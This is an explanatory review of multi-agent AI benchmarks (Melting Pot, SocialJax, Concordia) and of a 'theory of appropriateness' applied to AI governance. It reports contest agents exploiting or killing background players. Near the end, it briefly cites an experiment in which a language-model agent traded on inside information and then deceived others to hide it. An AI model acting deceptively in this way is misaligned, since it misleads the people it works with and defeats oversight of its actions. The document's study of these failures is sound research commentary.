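Teams submitted agents for four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and Territory: Rooms, where players claim and defend areas of a map. They could practise on 22 public scenarios. The 23 teams in the final then faced 51 hidden scenarios, although teams had been able to get scores on 12 of them for ten days beforehand. Eight teams beat the best algorithm from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

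The winning entry used separate hand-written rules for each game rather than machine learning, and its programmers improved the rules by watching the agents play. In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest harvested apples. A cleaner switched to harvesting once it had seen enough other players in the river, leaving the cleaning to them. In Territory: Rooms, the agents fired a beam in a set pattern to identify one another and attacked players who didn't return the signal.

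Other successful teams used reinforcement learning. One designed extra rewards for each game, such as one for cleaning at useful times. Another shared a single network among its agents. A third trained its agents for the group's total reward and added some hand-written strategies, but did badly in Allelopathic Harvest after confusing red with blue, a mistake it noticed only on the last day.

Teams with high scores often left the background players with low returns, and this effect was strongest among the hand-written entries. In one episode, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory. The top two teams owed their places to high scores in a few games and did very poorly in others.

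Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged these problems. They had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't accounted for hand-written rules. They concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately, used more varied scenarios and included several measures of social welfare.

A later analysis supports part of this criticism. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used a statistical model to estimate the social abilities of the contest entries, such as reciprocity and following conventions. Higher-scoring entries were especially good in scenarios that did not call for these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have focused on situations where cooperation brought little advantage.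 The evidence is only suggestive, because the model used just seven of the organisers' 16 labels for what a scenario demands, and a scenario without those seven demands could still have required another kind of cooperation. Leibo and Trivedi are co-authors, so the analysis comes partly from the benchmark's own developers.

### Cost, fixed co-players and language models

Melting Pot also requires over 1,000 processors or a very long wait, according to Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *SocialJax*. They noted that the code for the original baseline algorithms isn't public. They rebuilt nine environments, based mainly on Melting Pot's, so that thousands of copies could run at once on a graphics processor. A billion steps of Coins took under three hours in their version, compared with about 150 hours in Melting Pot with one common training library and 1,300 with another. Their version of Clean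 Up was 50 to 140 times faster.

The faster version also provided more evidence on shared rewards. In Clean Up, agents rewarded only for their own apples earned nothing, and agents that shared rewards equally earned 970. Agents that valued another player's reward half as much as their own did best, with 1,780. This fits the 2021 conclusion that neither pure self-interest nor complete sharing is ideal. But Guo and colleagues mostly compared algorithms by their returns with familiar partners, so this result doesn't show whether these agents would do well with strangers.

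The contest organisers reduced the computation needed more simply, by shrinking the image each agent receives from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, and found no significant loss of performance. Leibo also co-wrote *SocialJax*, so the faster version is partly a response from Melting Pot's developers.

Some researchers make reasonable use of the games without testing how agents treat unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and tested agents on four games with a single shared reward and excluded the test scenarios. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used three games to check whether an agent's behaviour revealed which of ten personalities it was following. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) did keep pre-trained teammates in its tests on six games.

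The fixed co-players are a further limitation. Using the same bots makes studies comparable, but it also lets researchers tune their agents to those bots, even by accident. Leibo and colleagues expected that better learning methods would produce better bots for new scenarios. The contest did add new scenarios, but the organisers suspected they were too similar to the practice ones. New bots also wouldn't solve the deeper problem that the bots don't learn during a test. Some react to what others do, but Melting Pot can't show what happens when strangers keep adapting to each other.

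Work with language models has started to address this. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a successor contest that kept the unfamiliar partners but used language-model agents. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) again used Clean Up and a game of shared apple orchards, but with hidden rules that change between episodes. In their version of Clean Up, for example, players must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Each episode has five trials with the same rules, and the models keep notes between trials, so they can learn about the game and the other players.

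The researchers tested eight models in teams of five copies. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games, but every team eventually used up the apples in the orchard game. Discovering the rules often raised returns without making cooperation last. In Clean Up, fewer agents did the cleaning over time. When five different models played together, one cooperative agent kept the river clean, which lowered its own return, but it couldn't stop the orchard's apples from running out. Each model played only three sets of rules per game, so the rankings are uncertain, but the failure in the orchard game is stronger evidence because it happened to every team.

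## Concordia and the theory of appropriateness: simulated societies built on language models

Concordia agents start with a large language model, which has already absorbed a great deal about how people talk and behave, whereas Melting Pot agents start with no knowledge of the world and learn from reward, often over a billion steps. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced the Concordia library in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), and called simulations of this kind generative agent-based models. Much of the same group later built a theory of human social behaviour on this design and used the theory to argue about how AI systems should behave.

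### What a language model changes

A researcher can change how a Concordia agent behaves by editing a sentence in its description. If the description includes "Alice is vegetarian", the model will probably have her order a different dinner, with no retraining. The researcher also doesn't have to define a reward, whereas the modeller in the orchard example had to assign a number to every outcome before an agent could learn. Vezhnevets and colleagues see this requirement as a general weakness of game theory, because modellers often don't know how everyone's choices combine into payoffs.

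The language model predicts how a text about an agent would continue, and the continuation becomes the agent's action. The agent doesn't compare possible futures and pick the best, but it can still pursue a goal if the text gives it one.

Each decision also leaves a written record, so an auditor can read the text that led to an action and judge whether the action was reasonable given that text. When an action is a mistake, the fault lies with the language model if the action was unreasonable, and otherwise with the parts of the agent that assembled the text. This check doesn't reveal what happened inside the model, and Vezhnevets and colleagues say that powerful agents of this kind would not necessarily be safer than ones that maximise a goal.

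### One turn in a snowed-in pub

In one of Concordia's examples, four friends are stuck in a snowed-in pub, and two of them are in dispute over a crashed car. The agents' design is based on a proposal by the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen that people act as though answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? In code, each question is a component, a module that produces a short piece of text for the agent to use.

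The other main part is the game master, which determines what happens when agents say what they are trying to do. The name comes from tabletop role-playing games, where one player narrates the world and the others control characters. The table shows one turn, with invented details.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Alice observes | Bob says the repair to her car can't have cost much. |
| She retrieves memories | Bob crashed the car last week. The garage sent her a large bill. |
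| What kind of situation is this? | A dispute between friends who can't leave. |
| What kind of person am I? | Alice is direct and likes to settle things with facts. |
| What does such a person do here? | She would get proof of the price before arguing further. |
| Alice attempts an action | Alice phones the garage. |
| The game master decides the outcome | The storm has cut the phone line, so the call fails. |
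| The others observe | Bob and Charlie see the call fail. Dana, who is in the cellar, learns nothing. |

Alice's memory is a collection of sentences, and the agent retrieves only the relevant ones because a whole life story would not fit into the model's input. If z stands for the text from her components and f for the template that arranges it into a prompt, her action is a sample from the language model p:

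a ~ p(· | f(z)).

The game master works in much the same way. It has its own memory and components, which describe the state of the world, and it produces the event e from that description and the attempted action:

e ~ p(· | f(z_GM), a).

The game master can also use ordinary code. If Bob offers Alice £200 but has only £20, a component that tracks money can block the payment, even if the language model rates it as plausible. Vezhnevets and colleagues call quantities like money grounded variables, and researchers choose them for each experiment. After each event, the game master updates its records, and the next agent takes a turn.

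### From a fixed game master to a construction kit

The 2023 game master both ran and narrated the simulation. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, described a second version that separates these jobs. Agapiou did not co-write that paper, but he still contributed regularly to the code. In the second version, players and game masters are both "entities", containers that get all their behaviour from the components a user puts in them. A separate engine runs the loop. It can have everyone act at once, as in a market, in turn, as in a conversation, or at any time, as on social media.

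Each entity has many components that supply context but exactly one that chooses the action, so a researcher can swap the decision method without changing the rest. The library also includes "prefabs", ready-made sets of components to copy and adjust. Vezhnevets and colleagues had three kinds of user in mind: people who want to compare AI systems, people who want good stories and people who want realistic models of society. They think one library can serve all three but a single scenario can't, because a rule that improves the story may make the simulation less realistic.

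Concordia still takes some programming skill to use. In 2026, the United Nations University released a web application that lets people build Concordia simulations by filling in forms, which makes the library available to more researchers but doesn't make the simulations more realistic. The university says the library's standard examples with two to four agents take 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, although its introduction to the tool in May put a simple four-agent scenario at around 350. The tool's developers published its code after presenting a paper on it at the SIMULTECH conference in Porto, according to the university's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026).

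### The contest

Concordia's best-documented use as a test is a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. Chandler Smith and colleagues, including Agapiou, reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent.

Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams could not win by paying for a better one. Teams wrote only the surrounding code, which controlled what the agent remembered and which questions it asked itself.

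In the five types of game, merchants haggled over fruit, friends tried to agree on a pub, workers decided whether to strike, village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played a series of small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. As in Melting Pot, agents met unfamiliar co-players, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as visitors. Teams didn't know the final scenarios or which character's life story their agent would receive.

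The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding ways for others to gain too, a sensible response to the main weakness of the Melting Pot contest. A few scenarios included uncooperative co-players to test whether agents could avoid being exploited.

The organisers rescaled scores to between 0 and 1, as in Melting Pot, but set the limits at the worst and best possible results in each scenario. The average score was 0.426. No people played the scenarios, so it is hard to say how poor that is. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent", which is a more informative comparison.

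The ranking used Elo ratings, and the top five entries then played one another and the rational agent. The fourth-placed entry won, while the leader from the first stage came last, behind the rational agent. Three other ranking methods put the first-stage leader fourth of the six, so its exact position is uncertain. An entry's results with the organisers' bots were evidently a poor guide to its results with other strong entries.

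Agents struggled most when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best entries from the rational agent, and the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some agents also lost track of their task or acted selfishly, contrary to the strategy in their own code.

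Smith and colleagues often blame the language model for these failures. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and current models are far stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to what today's agents can do. Several teams also did much better in the practice scenarios than in the 14 final ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents too closely to the practice set. But better models still had trouble cooperating in the 2026 tests on Clean Up and the shared orchard.

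### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Using Concordia to model society requires more than the equal conditions that a contest needs. Its agents also have to behave like real people, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. A language model may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of how its members behave, especially for minorities. Its training data includes many papers on the prisoner's dilemma, so its choices in that game may come from the literature. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change the result.

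Vezhnevets and colleagues raised all these problems themselves in 2023 and said they did not know how to solve the first two. They rank the kinds of evidence that could support a simulation. The strongest comes from comparing its predictions with new measurements of real people, using data that could not have influenced the model. Controlled experiments come next, followed by observational data and then agreement with existing theory. They recommend varying the wording of prompts to check that irrelevant details don't matter, but say this cannot replace a test on real behaviour. They also think the standard should depend on the use, so a simulation that helps a researcher choose what to study next needs less support than one that guides public policy.

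This is a reasonable standard, but the 2023 paper did not meet it. Its examples are illustrations, and the team had not yet checked whether agents given a personality description showed that personality. The contest later provided some discouraging evidence. If agents drift from the strategy in their own code, a researcher can't assume that they will keep matching a description of a person. Agents built on a stronger model may drift less, but that also needs testing.

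The standard also limits how much work a simulation can save. Vezhnevets and colleagues accept that success on one research question doesn't automatically carry over to another, so each new use needs its own check. They would relax this requirement for people who are hard to study, such as those who distrust pollsters but write a lot online. But stereotypes would be hardest to detect in simulations of these people, because there is so little to compare the simulations with.

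### Behaviour as pattern completion

The theory papers use the language-model agent as a model of the human mind. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first version of the theory, and Leibo and colleagues published a narrower and more formal version in March 2026. Agapiou co-wrote both papers. In them, appropriateness means what counts as fitting behaviour for a given kind of person in a given situation.

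They propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She is hungry and remembers that she likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she still won't eat the plate, although she has no specific memory that plates are inedible. That knowledge is in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

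Social order then builds up in three stages. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. The 2026 paper defines this with a thought experiment in which Alice remembers ten greetings between colleagues, all handshakes, and someone could replace a fraction f of those memories with bows. She is sensitive to the convention if she becomes more likely to bow as f rises, and if replacing all ten makes her less likely to shake hands than before. One person who starts bowing adds very little to everyone else's memories, so changing a convention usually takes a group.

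A sanction is something people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. It works partly by informing bystanders. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister never hears the remark.

A norm is behaviour that a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages among strangers. A family's way of celebrating birthdays is a convention but not a norm in this sense, because it applies only within that family.

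Norms can be explicit or implicit. People can state an explicit norm, such as a law, as a rule, and it affects their behaviour only when they recall it. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, is stored in the weights and works without deliberation. Explicit norms can become implicit with repetition. Leibo and colleagues use this distinction to explain why distraction interferes with careful reasoning but leaves most everyday manners intact. They also think implicit norms usually override explicit ones when the two conflict, and compare this with how retraining a language model changes its behaviour more reliably than giving it an instruction.

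### Rationality as a norm

Leibo and colleagues direct their 2026 paper mainly against rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour as the pursuit of the highest reward or utility. They regard listing the options, predicting their consequences and choosing the best as one learned procedure among many. Economists follow it partly because journals reject papers that don't. Hadza bow makers in Tanzania make effective hunting bows, but many explain their designs by saying that this is the Hadza way, and expert makers are unaware of some of the trade-offs in those designs.

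The theory's clearest advantage is that it allows preferences to change. A rational-choice model usually takes a person's tastes as given. If someone moves from rock to electronic music, a method that infers one fixed set of preferences from behaviour has difficulty explaining the change. In this theory, new memories and new company make a different choice more likely. The theory also makes taboos on harmless foods easier to explain, because a norm needs only precedent and sanctions, and its content can be arbitrary.

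This was a change of direction for the group. The 2026 paper classifies the 2021 study of public sanctions, which Agapiou co-wrote, as a rational-choice account because that study's agents learned from numerical rewards that the researchers had to specify.

Several parts of the theory remain untested. The 2026 paper labels as conjectures the claims that a population with established norms will tend to keep them and that newcomers will adopt them. Much of the theory's account of social stability depends on these two claims. The paper also leaves open how the network learns from a person's own experience. One of the five facts the theory is meant to explain, that sanctions support norms, follows directly from its definition of a norm, so explaining that fact adds little support for the theory.

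Rational-choice theorists explain arbitrary conventions as games with several stable outcomes. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. They say sanctions make cooperation worthwhile by leaving people who don't cooperate worse off. Leibo and colleagues accept that such theories can explain many of the same facts, but argue that their own theory is simpler because it requires only pattern completion, whereas rational choice requires a drive to maximise and a utility function for each situation.

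That argument is weaker than it looks. The single mechanism is a network trained on a vast record of human behaviour, so the assumptions missing from the theory may be implicit in the training data. If people do respond to incentives, the network will have learned to imitate that, and its success won't show that incentives are unnecessary for explaining behaviour. Almost any behaviour is also a likely continuation of some set of memories, so the theory is hard to refute unless researchers specify the memories in advance. The 2024 paper also concedes that finding food and other practical skills are "home territory" for reward-based theories, although it offers its own explanation through social learning.

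The theory is more convincing as a way to build simulations than as a replacement for rational choice. Leibo and colleagues partly invite this reading, since they wrote in 2024 that they were not describing how humans "really are" and that a theory should be judged by its usefulness.

### What the theory implies for AI

Leibo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that alignment is a poor guide to governing AI. They argue that alignment research tends to assume people share a deep, perhaps hidden, objective that AI should discover and serve. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. They believe many moral disagreements would persist however long people thought about them. In their view, societies hold together anyway because they have laws, courts and shared manners for handling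 conflict, and trying to align AI with common values may lead one group to impose its values on the rest.

They therefore oppose a single standard of behaviour for all AI systems. Swearing is acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a kindergarten teaching assistant, so a system designed to suit both will serve neither well. They prefer many systems that communities of users can customise. Every decision about a shared system will disappoint some people, and they consider it essential to keep those people engaged in society.

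In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues also doubt some older arguments about AI risk. Researchers once worried that a cleaning robot would be unable to tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone, because nobody could write a reward that covered every such case. A language model can already distinguish the two, so Leibo and colleagues consider stories about machines that grant wishes too literally to be unrealistic. They also dispute that preventing AI from killing everyone is a neutral goal, because spending money on it now means spending less on other things that people value. They present this as a dispute about priorities and do not estimate how likely such a catastrophe is.

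The case against a single set of values for humanity is strong, but it is much weaker against the narrower aim of getting a system to do what its developers or users intend, which doesn't require humanity to agree on anything. A community that writes its own rules for an AI system still needs the system to follow them, not just understand them, and that is an alignment problem too. The 2023 Concordia paper describes another team's experiment in which a language-model agent traded on inside information and then deceived others to hide it.

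Leibo and colleagues were optimistic partly because the most powerful systems in 2024 had learned by imitating people rather than through reinforcement learning. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train models to reason and carry out long tasks, so the older worries about badly specified rewards are more relevant than the paper suggests.

Appropriateness can also be a bad standard. The paper acknowledges that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that present norms leave women with more than their share of unrewarding work. An AI system that fitted in perfectly with its community would help maintain norms like these. The theory can describe how people change such norms, usually by acting together, but it doesn't specify when an AI system should refuse to follow one.
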